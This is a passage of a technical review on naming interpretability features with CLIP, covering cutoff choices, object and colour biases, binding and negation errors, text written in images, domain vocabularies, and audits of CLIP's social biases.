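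The table shows how many matches passed in SAEs with 6,144 features. Of the two Matryoshka SAEs, the reverse-weighted one gives more weight in training to reconstructions from few active features.

| SAE | Cosine above 0.42 | Above 0.42, one word per feature | Ratio above 2 | All three rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, λ = 0.03 | 3,308 | 874 | 380 | 97 |
| ReLU, λ = 0.003 | 896 | 217 | 395 | 29 |
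| ReLU, λ = 0.001 | 351 | 77 | 169 | 8 |
| TopK, k = 32 | 4,081 | 1,021 | 999 | 216 |
| TopK, k = 64 | 3,797 | 873 | 1,322 | 238 |
| TopK, k = 128 | 2,141 | 455 | 1,508 | 211 |
| TopK, k = 256 | 943 | 168 | 1,579 | 134 |
| Matryoshka, reverse weighting | 1,136 | 237 | 1,429 | 140 |
| Matryoshka, uniform weighting | 907 | 195 | 1,254 | 125 |

The last column counts at most one word per feature, so dividing it by 6,144 gives the share of features that kept a name. That share was 2.3 per cent for the reverse-weighted Matryoshka SAE, 3.5 per cent for TopK with k = 32, and between 0.1 and 1.6 per cent for the ReLU SAEs.

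Zaigrajew and colleagues instead give percentages of "37,445 neurons", but the layer has only 6,144. The larger figure may be the number of words on their list. The 10 per cent they report for TopK is close to 4,081 divided by 37,445, and the counts above 0.42 fall by about three quarters or more when each feature keeps only one word. This suggests that the first column counts words, several of which can match the same feature. The model card, *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders (MSAE) for CLIP*, describes a list of 20,000 words, not 37,445, so the question remains open.

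The ratio rule is also unclear. Zaigrajew and colleagues describe it as comparing a feature's two best words. But then a feature for smiles that scored 0.59 with "smile" would lose its name if "smiling" scored 0.30, and because the list contains "blue", "blau" and "bleu", the rule would probably reject every feature for blue. They also say that the rule is meant to avoid attributes spread over several features, which would require comparing the two best features for one word. The results fit this second version better. When the ReLU SAE with λ = 0.03 grew from 6,144 to 24,576 features, the number of matches that passed the ratio rule fell from 380 to 45, as expected if single features had split into several similar ones.

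The choice of rule affects which SAE looks easiest to name. Zaigrajew and colleagues conclude that sparser SAEs have more nameable features. Among the TopK SAEs, the similarity threshold supports this conclusion, but the ratio rule gives the opposite order. When all three rules are applied together, k = 64 comes first.

### What an unnamed feature may represent

A feature can fail these filters because it has no recognisable content, because it responds to several unrelated things, or because the right word is missing from the list. The score doesn't distinguish between these cases.

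Suppose a feature for a single attribute has a cosine of 0.55 with the right word. A feature that combines two unrelated attributes equally would reach only about 0.39 with either word, because its vector lies halfway between them. A feature for arch bridges might also score 0.39 with "prague" if the list had no word for bridges. A meaningless feature could reach the same score by chance if the embeddings varied along only a few dimensions. A cutoff of 0.42 would reject all of these features, although the bridge feature could be named if the list included a word for bridges.

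A feature can also activate strongly even though its best-matching name fails the filters. In the TopK SAE with k = 32, Zaigrajew and colleagues found 113 cases where an ImageNet image produced an activation above 15, but only six involved a feature whose name had passed the filters. With k = 256, eight of 12 did. They suggest that the strongest activations in very sparse SAEs may come from features that represent something complex.

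A measure that doesn't use words can help to separate the cases. Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, calculate how similar the images that activate a feature are to each other:

monosemanticity = Σ aᵢ aⱼ sᵢⱼ / Σ aᵢ aⱼ

A feature's monosemanticity score is the average similarity between the embeddings of pairs of different images, with each pair weighted by the feature's activations on both images. Suppose a feature responds equally to many rockets and many mushrooms, with a similarity of 0.8 within each group and 0.3 between them. About half of the pairs cross the two groups, so the score is about 0.55. A feature for rockets alone would score 0.8. If a feature has a high score but no good name, the vocabulary probably lacks the right word.

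However, this score is not reliable on its own. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) compared several measures of how interpretable vision SAEs are, including monosemanticity. The measures did not correlate with each other or with how well a language model could predict activations from a written description of the feature. Someone still has to look at the images, and preferably try new words that might describe them.

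An unnamed feature is more likely to represent something real if it reappears when the SAE is trained again. If it doesn't reappear, that is weaker evidence against it, since an SAE may miss a rare but recognisable attribute. According to the Kempner Institute's *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces*, two runs with different random seeds can learn considerably different features, although the most frequently active ones are more consistent.

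### Cutoffs for activation matching

Oikarinen and Weng based their cutoff for SoftWPMI on human judgements. Two evaluators each looked at the ten most activating images for 500 features and judged whether the name fitted. A "yes" counted as 1, a "maybe" as 0.5 and a "no" as 0, and the average was 0.655. Oikarinen and Weng then chose 0.16, the lowest cutoff at which the remaining names averaged at least 0.75.

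This cutoff leaves names on 70 per cent of the features in Oikarinen and Weng's ResNet-18 and 78 per cent in their ResNet-50. They describe the rest as features without a simple explanation. But the names below the cutoff still averaged 0.53 in the ratings, so many of them must have fitted at least partly.

Human ratings have a chance level too. In a later study, crowdworkers rated randomly chosen words 2.61 on average on a scale from 1 to 5, and CLIP-Dissect's names 3.57. A researcher who sets a cutoff from ratings should therefore include some random names for comparison.

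How to interpret a SoftWPMI score of 0.16 also depends on the word list. With 20,000 words and the low value of a that Oikarinen and Weng use, CLIP gives a typical word a probability of around 1 in 20,000, far below the floor of 0.002 to 0.03 that soft membership sets for each image's factor. In this range, the score is roughly proportional to the difference between the word's probabilities on this feature's top images and on those of other features. Removing a random half of the other words roughly doubles these probabilities and therefore the score, so the cutoff would have to rise to about 0.32 to keep the same names.

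Dorszewski and colleagues use each layer's average score as its cutoff instead of a fixed number. In the four vision transformers they studied, the cutoffs averaged between 0.17 and 0.21, and an average of 309 to 331 of the 768 features in each layer (40 to 43 per cent) received names. In ResNet-50, 32 of 64 features passed the cutoff in the first layer and 893 of 2,048 in the last.

A cutoff set at the average score adapts to the word list and the probe images, but it can't show how many features should be named. Unless all the scores are equal, some will be above average even in a layer of meaningless features. Dorszewski and colleagues acknowledge that their rule can hide differences between models. DINOv2 scored higher than the other transformers, so a fixed cutoff would have found more concepts in it.

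Some doubtful names also pass. Across all the models, 1,450 different words remained after the cutoff, including "itinerary", "habit", "firefox" and "aaa".

### Why cutoffs don't carry over between CLIP models

A cutoff chosen for one CLIP model may be far too strict or too lenient for another, because CLIP's training doesn't fix the absolute size of its cosines. The probability that CLIP gives a text depends on the cosine multiplied by the learned scale s. A model with a scale of 40 would give every text the same probability as a model with a scale of 80 and cosines half as large. If the second model's feature-word cosines were also half as large, a match of 0.50 in the first model would be 0.25 in the second and fail a cutoff of 0.42.

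SoftWPMI doesn't solve this problem, because it replaces the learned scale with the constant a. A model with a wider spread of cosines produces larger differences in probability and usually gives the best words higher scores.

The chance level also changes with the number of dimensions. For 20,000 words, it is an estimated 0.20 in 512 dimensions, 0.16 in 768 and 0.14 in 1,024. The modality gap and any correction for it can also shift the cosines. Even within one model, preprocessing can make a cutoff useless. After Zaigrajew and colleagues removed the SAE's bias from the word embeddings, a cutoff of 0.42 would have left them with no names. A researcher who changes the CLIP model, the list or the preprocessing should measure the chance level again or rate a new sample of names.

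### Features that need several names

Some features don't get a good name because no single word describes them, even though a combination of words would. Oikarinen and Weng tried two-word names. For each feature, they took the 100 best single words and scored pairs of them as new texts, which gives at most 9,900 ordered pairs. They found the first results promising but say the search needs to be more efficient and consistent.

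A two-word text suits a feature that responds to a combination, such as red cars, but is less suitable for a polysemantic feature. "Rocket mushroom" would be a poor name for the DINO feature that responds to rockets and morel mushrooms, because few of its images show both. A better name would be "rocket or mushroom", scoring each image by whichever word fits it better. Compositional Explanations, a 2020 method by Mu and Andreas, searches for logical combinations like this, but only among Broden's annotated concepts. Oikarinen and Weng estimate that the method takes more than 200 times as long as CLIP-Dissect.

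Another approach is to keep several separate words. WWW, by Ahn and colleagues, does this with a threshold that adapts to the feature. A simple rule of this type would keep every word that scores at least 95 per cent of the top score. But it can favour synonyms over a second meaning. If "rocket" scores 0.39, "spaceship" 0.38 and "mushroom" 0.36, the rule keeps "rocket" and "spaceship" and drops "mushroom".

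In direction matching, a researcher could avoid this by removing the best word's contribution from the feature's vector before looking for another. For a feature vector d and a word embedding T of length one, the remainder is

r = d − (d · T) T

Suppose the feature's vector is (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the best word is "rocket". The remainder is then (0, 0.6, 0).

| Word | Text embedding | Cosine with the feature | Cosine with the remainder |
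|---|---|---|---|
| rocket | (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 | 0 |
| spaceship | (0.98, 0, 0.20) | 0.78 | 0 |
| mushroom | (0, 1, 0) | 0.60 | 1.00 |

"Spaceship" no longer matches, because it shares its meaning with "rocket", while "mushroom" now matches perfectly. Some word will always match the remainder best, so the researcher should stop when that word's cosine with the remainder falls to the chance level. Centring is important here because real word embeddings overlap more than those in the example.

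In activation matching, the researcher could sort a feature's top images into groups with similar CLIP embeddings and name each group separately. Naming strongly and moderately activating images separately may also help, since Oikarinen and Weng note that some features may do different things at different activation levels.

Sometimes a group of features needs one name. Chiaburu and colleagues cite Bhalla and colleagues (2026), who recommend studying concept manifolds, which are continuous regions of a representation, instead of individual directions. For example, a face network might represent the angle of the head with several features, each active over part of the range. "Head angle" would describe the whole group, but a name for a single feature would have to specify its range of angles.

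## Errors that come from how CLIP reads images and words

A feature's name depends on either which words CLIP matches to the images that activate the feature or which word CLIP places closest to the feature's vector. The chosen word may not describe what makes the feature respond, so a name can be wrong even when the right word is on the list and the best match scores well above chance.

### Naming another network's features and naming CLIP's own

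Suppose CLIP gives a photograph of a yellow aubergine a high score for "lemon". If the photograph is a probe image for another network, "lemon" could become the name of a feature that responds to aubergines, even if that network never confuses aubergines with lemons. A person looking at the feature's top images would see no lemons and reject the name.

If the feature belongs to an SAE trained on CLIP, the same photograph may activate CLIP's lemon feature. The name again doesn't fit the picture, but this time it describes the feature correctly, and the mistake is in how CLIP represents the aubergine. Before rejecting the name, the person would need to check how the feature responds to real lemons and to other yellow things. CLIP's scores can't reveal the confusion, because the same image encoder produces both the feature's activation and the image embedding used in the score.

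CLIP can also misname its own features. A separate text encoder computes the word embeddings, so a word's embedding may lie close to a direction that represents something else. A person, or a model that doesn't rely on CLIP, can often detect the error by comparing the name with the images.

In both cases, a judge who looks only at the top images will miss some errors. If those images all show cows on grass, "cow" and "grass" both describe them correctly. To find out which one the feature responds to, the judge needs images that show one without the other.

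### Objects and scenes outscore attributes

CLIP-Dissect sometimes gives features higher-level names than they warrant, such as "zebra" for stripes and "underwater" for blue. In an early layer of ResNet-50, four of the features that Oikarinen and Weng display are named "snorkeling", though the captioning model MILAN described them mainly as blue or green objects. A lack of simpler words in the word list doesn't explain these names, since CLIP-Dissect named other features in the same layer "green" and "stripes".

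*Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) traces this object bias to captions that contain less information than the images they describe. A photograph of a zebra may show stripes, dry grass and strong sunlight, but its caption may mention only the zebra. Training rewards an image embedding for matching the caption, so the embedding emphasises what captions usually mention. The paper supports this explanation with experiments that varied how much information the images and captions shared.

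The same paper found that object bias doesn't in itself make a model worse at recognising attributes. The naming errors are consistent with this finding, because tests of attribute recognition usually compare attributes with each other. CLIP may reliably separate "striped" from "spotted" and still score "zebra" above both on a picture of a zebra. When the vocabulary is a list of 20,000 common words, "striped" is also compared with the names of striped objects.

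A researcher can reduce this competition by naming each feature twice, once from the full list and once from a list of attributes only. If the two names are "zebra" and "striped", the researcher can choose between them by checking whether the feature also activates on striped shirts and awnings. The attribute list alone would not be enough, because it would also name a feature "striped" if the feature responded only to zebras.

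CLIP's bias toward scenes can also affect conclusions about a whole network. In a vision transformer trained to classify objects, Oikarinen and Weng noticed that the features with the highest scores had names of places, such as "kitchens" and "highways". The network may have learned to represent places, but CLIP's bias could produce the same pattern because its scores determined both the names and the ranking of the features. Testing the "kitchens" feature on close-ups of pans and taps would help show whether it activates only when a room is visible.

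### Colours and their usual objects

Most photographs captioned "lemon" contain something yellow, so CLIP's embedding of the word probably represents the colour as well as the fruit. CLIP can therefore match a yellow feature to "lemon" or a lemon feature to "yellow".

Gare and colleagues tested how much CLIP's recognition of fruit and vegetables depends on colour. They combined 37 classes with nine colours to make 333 phrases, such as "purple lemon", collected 20 web images for each, and removed irrelevant results by hand. CLIP classified 81.0 per cent of a standard test set correctly, but only 51.3 per cent of the images in the new set. When it was wrong, it often chose a class that usually has the colour shown, such as lemon for a yellow aubergine.

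Gare and colleagues attribute the whole fall of 30 percentage points to colour, but the new set also includes drawings and artificially coloured pictures, which may be harder to recognise in any colour. However, about one phrase in nine gives a fruit its usual colour, which would make the fall smaller. The experiment used only one CLIP model, with a ResNet-50 image encoder. The results are good evidence that unusual pictures of fruit confuse this model, but weaker evidence of how much colour alone contributes.

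They also tried replacing the colour words in a class's list of attributes, for example changing "yellow" to "purple" for a purple lemon. In early experiments this gave small gains but did not close the gap. Mentioning the right colour evidently doesn't override the colour already associated with the fruit's name.

*When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) provides better controlled images, in the form of 20,000 line drawings made from 220 objects and 25 neutral shapes. Each object appears in its usual colour and in an unusual one, with anywhere from none to all of its area coloured. A feature for yellow should respond to yellow shapes as well as yellow lemons, and more strongly as the coloured area grows, while a feature for lemons should respond to a lemon's outline in any colour. The drawings would be less useful for a network trained only on photographs, since its features might not respond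 to outlines.

### Word order, binding and negation

A phrase can contain the right words but describe the wrong thing. "A black hat and a white coat" and "a white hat and a black coat" use the same words, and only the word order shows which colour belongs to which item. Researchers use the term "binding" for the link between an attribute and its object.

CLIP's training does little to teach it binding, or which attribute belongs to which object. During training, CLIP picks an image's true caption from a large batch, and the other captions usually describe something else. If only one caption mentions a hat and a coat, CLIP can pick it without encoding whether the hat or the coat is black.

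Tests show that the weakness persists in newer models. *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares a model's accuracy when it judges the parts of a description separately and when it judges them together. The table gives the results for descriptions at the third level of complexity.

| Model | Parts judged together | Parts judged separately |
|---|---|---|
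| OpenCLIP | 28.8% | 41.3% |
| SigLIP 2 | 18.9% | 33.7% |
| CE-CLIP | 49.9% | 38.5% |

OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, and SigLIP 2 both do much worse when they have to combine the parts, and SigLIP 2 is the weaker of the two. CE-CLIP, a CLIP model trained further on descriptions of this kind, shows the opposite pattern, so targeted training can reduce the problem.

Attribute binding seems harder to fix than word order. Another fine-tuned CLIP, from *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026), improved by 21.9 per cent on a test of word order and 14.4 per cent on relations between objects, but only 5.8 per cent on attributes.

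CLIP's image encoder may represent which attribute belongs to which object even when CLIP's image-text scores don't reflect it. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh found that CLIP behaves like a bag of words when it compares images with texts, but not within images or texts alone. A feature could therefore respond specifically to black hats, while CLIP could score "black hat" almost as high for a white hat worn with a black coat as for a black hat.

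Single-word names avoid the problem because they don't pair an attribute with an object. Longer names need to be tested on images with the attributes swapped. If a feature is named "black hat", the researcher can compare its activations on images of black hats worn with white coats and images of white hats worn with black coats. CLIP's choice of a name doesn't show which pairing the feature responds to, even if the swapped phrase is missing from the top of the ranking.

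Word position matters more in long texts. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) swapped the first two sentences of detailed captions, so that the summary sentence came second. All four encoders tested became worse at finding the right caption for an image, and SigLIP 2's performance fell the most, by 8.5 per cent. This should hardly affect names of one or two words, but researchers who use full descriptions as candidates should put the distinguishing attribute first.

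Negation can cause a feature to receive the opposite of its correct name. Captions seldom mention what is missing from a picture, so a text that mentions a beard usually accompanies a picture of one. The embedding of "no beard" may therefore lie close to that of "beard", and a beard feature could be named "no beard". This matters for faces because one of CelebA's labels is "No_Beard".

The researcher can use the annotations to test a phrase like "no beard" before adding it to the list. The phrase should score higher on clean-shaven faces than on bearded ones. If it doesn't, "clean-shaven" is a better candidate because it describes something visible.

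### Text written in the image

Web captions often repeat words that appear in the picture, such as a book title or the name on a shop sign, so CLIP has learned to read. Written words can then override the objects around them. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a picture of a cat with "Goose" written across it, which CLIP classifies as a goose.

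In tests, five sizes of CLIP correctly identified the object in an average of 81.5 per cent of ordinary ImageNet photographs. On four collections of images with misleading text, their average was between 45.6 and 57.7 per cent. The collections contain different images, so the text may not account for the entire difference.

When CLIP names another network's features, text in the probe images can lead it to choose an unrelated name. Suppose a face network has a feature for plain backgrounds, and most of the images that activate it strongly come from one photo agency that prints "news" in the corner. CLIP may name the feature "news" even though the face network doesn't recognize words. A person would probably notice the watermark, and covering it would show whether it affects the feature.

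Text is a harder problem for CLIP's own features, because some of them do respond to it. Liu and colleagues found features whose top images look unrelated but contain similar words. The images in one group contained "Tamron" or "Tabor". A feature named "goose" might respond to the bird, the written word or both, and all three would match the text embedding of "goose". Removing the word from some images and adding it to others shows which the feature responds to.

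A test that relies on visual similarity can also make features that respond to text look meaningless. Liu and colleagues compute the average similarity between the CLIP embeddings of a feature's top images, and these features tend to score low. The monosemanticity score of Pach and colleagues could likewise be low for a feature with a single, easily stated meaning.

Liu and colleagues reduced the effect of misleading text by finding the attention heads (small components of CLIP's image encoder) that specialise in text and preventing them from drawing on the image patches. With the version that did best on most tests with misleading text, accuracy on such tests rose to between 71 and 77 per cent, while accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 0.4 percentage points.

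A researcher naming another network's features could use this altered CLIP to score the probe images, since the network under study would stay the same. The altered CLIP would be less suitable for features that respond to writing, like the one in ResNet-152 that CLIP-Dissect correctly linked to text. If the researcher were naming CLIP's own features, altering the encoder would change those features.

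### Parts that are missing from the picture

CLIP can give a high score to something that isn't in an image if it usually appears in similar images. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*. A concept bottleneck model first scores an image for a list of concepts and then classifies it using only those scores. When the scores come from CLIP, they are the same kind of evidence that activation matching uses.

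For each test, Kazmierczak and colleagues chose a part typical of one class and absent from another. They compared CLIP's average score for the part on three groups of images, taken from a collection of monuments, a collection of birds and ImageNet. The scores are cosine similarities multiplied by 100.

| Images | Monuments | Birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical class, part visible | 18.16 | 15.58 | 19.35 |
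| Typical class, part not visible | 18.09 | 15.61 | 19.18 |
| Other class, part absent | 16.71 | 12.73 | 14.82 |
| Cases where images without the part scored higher than those with it, within the typical class | 40% | 50% | 40% |

The scores depend heavily on the class and hardly at all on whether the part is visible. The result for birds is no better than chance, because images without the part would score higher about half the time if the scores contained no information about visibility.

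One reason for caution is that images in which a part isn't visible are often close-ups, and Kazmierczak and colleagues acknowledge that this raises those images' scores. CLIP might therefore detect parts somewhat better in images taken from the same distance.

These results suggest that CLIP is a poor guide to which part of an object a feature responds to. The top images for a bicycle handlebar feature may also show wheels, pedals and saddles. Even if some images cut off the wheels, CLIP may score "wheel" highly because it recognises a bicycle. Cropping each image around the feature's activation, as FALCON does, removes some context. But a close-up of handlebars still suggests a bicycle, so it may also raise the score for "wheel".

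Kazmierczak and colleagues tried to separate the object from its context within CLIP's score. Their method, CHILI, splits the score into contributions from each image patch and attention head. It gives more weight to heads whose contributions overlap with outlines of the concept, and keeps only the weighted contributions. The chance that a randomly chosen image with the concept scores above one without it rose from 50 to 60 per cent on ImageNet, from 55 to 59 per cent on monuments and from 49 to 53 per cent on birds. The gains are modest, and the method needs annotated outlines, which CLIP-Dissect was designed to avoid.

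Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) point out in *Beyond Semantics* that a CLIP feature labelled "dog" might combine evidence from the whole animal or respond mainly to a patch of fur. To distinguish local features from those that depend on wider context, they cut two overlapping crops from each of a feature's top five images, one shifted by a single image patch, and compare where the feature is active in the shared area. The active area should stay in place for a feature tied to local content, but may move for one that depends on the whole image.

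This test can show that a name needs checking, but it can't establish by itself whether "dog" or "fur" is the better name. If the "dog" feature stays fixed to small areas, the researcher could test it on close-ups of fur and on dogs with very short coats.

### A grass feature named "cow"

Several of these errors can combine. In one invented example, a network has a feature that responds to grass. Eight of its ten most activating probe images show cows in a field, and the other two show empty lawns. CLIP scores "cow" above "grass" on the cow pictures because captions usually mention the animal.

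| Top images | Number | CLIP's score for "cow" | CLIP's score for "grass" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 8 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Empty lawns | 2 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Average | | 0.258 | 0.246 |

"Cow" has the higher average, so it becomes the name. WPMI without its correction would rank the two words the same way, because they share a denominator in each image's probabilities. The correction would probably favour "cow" even more, since grass also appears in the top images of features for horses, picnics and football.

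A person who saw cows in eight out of ten of these images would probably accept the name. CLIP's scores are accurate, because the cow pictures contain cows. The error comes from treating the best description of the images as an explanation of the feature.

Adding images that separate grass from cows would reveal it.

| Added images | Feature for grass | Feature for cows | Feature for cows on grass |
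|---|---|---|---|
| Lawns, parks and football pitches without animals | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| Cows in barns, on roads and on beaches | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
| Sheep and horses on grass | Active | Inactive | Inactive |

Green walls and green cloth would also be useful, because a feature for the colour green would give the same results as the grass feature in all three rows.

If pictures of lawns replaced two of the cow pictures in the top ten, the averages would become 0.236 for "cow" and 0.252 for "grass", which would correct the name automatically. Pictures of cows in barns would never enter the top ten, because the grass feature is inactive on them. They provide evidence only if someone looks at the weak activations or uses a method with contrast images.

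CLIP's tendency to give inflated scores to things that aren't in an image makes the correction harder. With the scores in the table, "grass" wins if at least three of the ten images are lawns. If CLIP scored "cow" at 0.22 on empty lawns, because cows so often appear on grass, "grass" would need at least five lawns to win.

If the feature came from CLIP and was named by direction matching, adding images wouldn't change the name. The researcher could still use those images to test the name by measuring whether the feature responds to lawns or to cows in barns.

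### Rare words and special domains

CLIP can match a word to images correctly only if it learned the word's visual meaning in training. Gare and colleagues report that CLIP was 3 per cent accurate on iNaturalist, a dataset of plants, animals and other organisms, when the classes were labelled with scientific names. Accuracy rose to 7.25 per cent when they replaced each name with visual words chosen using a few example images. The words came from a general list of about 600 attributes, many of them meant for describing people, so a list suited to nature might have done better.

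CLIP gives even an unfamiliar word an embedding, so the word can still be chosen as a feature's name. Gare and colleagues scored ImageNet images against random strings and trained a linear classifier on the scores. The classifier reached 65.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 71.1 per cent when they used real attributes and 73.1 per cent when they used CLIP's image embeddings. Even a meaningless string defines a direction in CLIP's space, so its scores vary systematically with the content of an image. A consistent match between a rare word and a feature's top images therefore doesn't prove that CLIP has learned what the word means.

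Before adding a species name to the list, a researcher can do a basic check with a few labelled images. CLIP should score the name higher on pictures of that species than on pictures of related species. If it doesn't, descriptive phrases such as "spotted wing" are safer, though less specific.

Images, like words, can fall outside what CLIP learned in training. Oikarinen and Weng warn that CLIP-Dissect may not work directly on networks for specialised tasks, such as classifying astronomical images, and suggest using a CLIP-like model trained for the domain.

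Even with a domain-specific encoder, building a good vocabulary can still be difficult. In *MedSAE*, Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE on MedCLIP, a model that learned from chest X-rays and medical reports. They could in principle have named the SAE's features by direction matching, but decided against it because a robust medical vocabulary is hard to build.

Instead of using a list, the researchers showed each feature's top images to MedGemma, a medical model that can generate text, and asked what the images had in common. One answer was "Right-sided pleural effusion with possible loculations", meaning fluid around the right lung that may have collected in separate pockets. This level of detail suggests why a list is hard to write, since a complete one would need many combinations of a condition with its location and severity. Binding errors could then attach the severity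 of one finding to another.

MedGemma also had to use each name to separate X-rays that activated the feature from an equal number of others, so guessing would be right half the time. It exceeded 70 per cent accuracy for 21 distinct names from the SAE and two from MedCLIP's original features. The SAE has 8,192 features, and several of the 21 names are variations on fluid in the lungs, so generating free descriptions hardly solved the naming problem either. Renzulli and colleagues say that medical experts still need to check the names.

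### Whether better encoders will remove these errors

Oikarinen and Weng argue that CLIP-Dissect will improve as better models appear, because a researcher can replace CLIP without changing the method. This holds for errors in the scores themselves, if the new encoder is better at the relevant task.

*Hide and Seek* (2026) shows that this depends on the images. It compares encoders, each with its best preprocessing, in a method that explains black-box models through concepts. Higher values are better.

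| Images | SigLIP | CLIP | OpenCLIP-H | Perception Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.633 | 0.409 | 0.354 | 0.573 |
| COCO-Stuff | 0.318 | 0.331 | 0.197 | 0.245 |

SigLIP is much better than CLIP on the faces in CelebA. SigLIP scores 0.525 even with its worst preprocessing, which is higher than CLIP's best score. CLIP is slightly ahead on COCO-Stuff, a collection of everyday scenes. OpenCLIP-H, a larger model, is worse than CLIP on both datasets. A researcher should therefore choose an encoder by comparing candidates on images and attributes like those in the study, not by size or release date.

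Adding a language model so that the system can generate free text doesn't guarantee a better description. In *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026), most of the multimodal language models tested identified the colours of counterintuitive objects only about 30 per cent of the time. These models combine an image encoder with a language model, so the errors could come from either part or both.

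Some naming errors would remain even with a perfect encoder. In the grass example, "cow" would still describe most of the top images better than "grass", and no encoder can supply a word missing from the list.

Replacing the encoder is more complicated when the features belong to CLIP, because direction matching needs the text encoder that shares CLIP's space. Switching to SigLIP's text encoder would require a learned map. The researcher could instead use activation matching, with CLIP supplying the activations and SigLIP scoring the probe images. This would help expose confusions specific to CLIP's image encoder. It would be less informative about errors that both models learned from web captions, such as associating lemons with yellow, because the models could agree on the same wrong name.

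## Social bias in names for features of people

Web captions associate some occupations with one gender. In *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) counted pronouns in the captions of LAION-400M. Among captions that contained "nurse" and a gendered pronoun, 69 per cent had a female pronoun. For "CEO", 74 per cent had a male one.

In the simplified model of Nguyen and colleagues, a word's text embedding points from the average of all images towards the average of the images that the word describes. If women appear in half of all pictures of people and in 69 per cent of the pictures of nurses, the embedding of "nurse" contains 0.19 times the difference between the average picture of a woman and the average picture of a man. Likewise, if women appear in aprons more often than men do, the embedding of "woman" contains a little of what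 distinguishes pictures with aprons.

A hypothetical feature that responds to aprons could be wrongly named "woman" if the list has no word for aprons, or if women wear most of the aprons in the probe images. Another that responds to dim lighting could wrongly be given an ethnic term if CLIP scores that term higher on dark photographs of faces.

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, tested how closely CLIP's associations with gender follow its captions. They used classifiers to label the perceived gender of nearly 200 million people in the dataset. For each of 2,261 words for social roles, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", they took the captions whose images showed only women or only men and calculated the share with women. They then measured CLIP's association between word c and gender:

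d(c) = (average cosine of c with images of women − average cosine of c with images of men) / (standard deviation of c's cosines with all these images)

The share of women in the training images explained between 57 and 71 per cent of the variation in d(c), depending on the pictures of women and men used. The results were similar for 12 CLIP models. A comparable analysis for race was inconclusive because too few captions combined the words with people who were not white.

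### What audits of CLIP have found

*Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021) reports an early audit at OpenAI that used 10,000 photographs from FairFace, a dataset of faces roughly balanced across seven racial groups. Annotators assigned these groups from people's appearance. CLIP had to choose from 14 labels that combined a racial group with a gender, three related to crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person") and four for animals. The table gives the percentage of each group that CLIP put in the crime and animal categories.

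| Group | Crime | Animal |
|---|---|---|
| White | 24.9 | 5.5 |
| Indian | 24.4 | 7.6 |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7 | 2.0 |
| Black | 16.4 | 14.4 |
| Latino | 10.8 | 3.7 |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| East Asian | 1.3 | 0.0 |

CLIP gave Black people an animal label far more often than any other group. It gave a crime label to 16.5 per cent of men and 9.8 per cent of women. The high rate of crime labels for white people is harder to interpret. According to Hamidieh and colleagues, CLIP links white people less strongly with the label "white" than it links other groups with their own labels. The correct label may therefore have scored lower than the crime labels.

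The choice of labels had a large effect. CLIP put 29.5 per cent of people aged 10 to 19 in a crime or animal category. After Agarwal and colleagues added the label "child", the figure fell to 14.7 per cent. For people in their thirties, it hardly changed.

Hamidieh and colleagues tested a much longer list, So-B-IT, which contains 374 words in categories such as occupation, criminal justice and behaviour. They measured associations in the same way as d(c), but compared each group with everyone else in FairFace. In OpenCLIP, the average similarity of "terrorist" to Middle Eastern faces was 1.05 standard deviations above its average for other faces. The crime-related word most strongly associated with Black faces was "felon" (0.37). "Immigrant" was associated with Latino faces (0.28), "ambitious" with men (0.53) and "bossy" with women (0.60).

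Hamidieh and colleagues also retrieved the 100 faces closest to each word. For "homemaker", more than half showed Indian women, who would make up about 7 per cent if CLIP favoured no group. They argue that such associations must come from the model, since the images contain only faces. But photographs of faces can differ in expression, headwear and lighting, which may not be spread evenly across groups.

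Hausladen and Knott (2024), in *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model*, avoided this problem by using synthetic faces, in which they could change one property at a time. Age, gender and race all affected how CLIP scored the faces for terms that psychologists use to study social judgments. The scores for Black women were especially extreme. Facial expression affected the scores more than age did, and lighting affected them about as much as age did. The effect of lighting makes the invented case more plausible, although the experiment didn't use ethnic terms.

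More recent audits suggest that the problem persists. Girrbach and colleagues found that images whose captions contained one of 63 crime-related words showed Middle Eastern people about three times as often as the dataset as a whole. Black people appeared 51 per cent more often, and white people 22 per cent less often. *When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (2026) examines image encoders that a text prompt can steer towards part of a picture. Crime prompts favoured Black faces more than occupation prompts did, by 0.047 on FairFace (interval 0.017 to 0.080) and 0.092 on synthetic images (0.011 to 0.172). Both intervals narrowly exclude zero.

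None of the 2.3 million expressions used to train that encoder's steering contained the words "criminal", "thief" or "terrorist", so the association probably came from components trained earlier. An encoder built on an older one can therefore have social associations that are absent from its own training texts.

### From classified images to feature names

All these audits measure how CLIP scores or classifies images of people, so they are only indirect evidence about feature names. They test whether a word fits some groups better than others, but a naming method picks the word that best fits a feature. "Terrorist" can fit one group much better than the others and still fit every face worse than "man" does.

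However, the correction for common words can cause such an association to determine the name. Suppose a feature responds to dark beards, most of its top images show Middle Eastern men, and the list has no word for beards. The numbers below are invented.

| Word | Product of CLIP's probabilities on the top images | Average product over the layer's features | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | 0.12 | 0.10 | 1.2 |
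| terrorist | 0.002 | 0.0004 | 5 |

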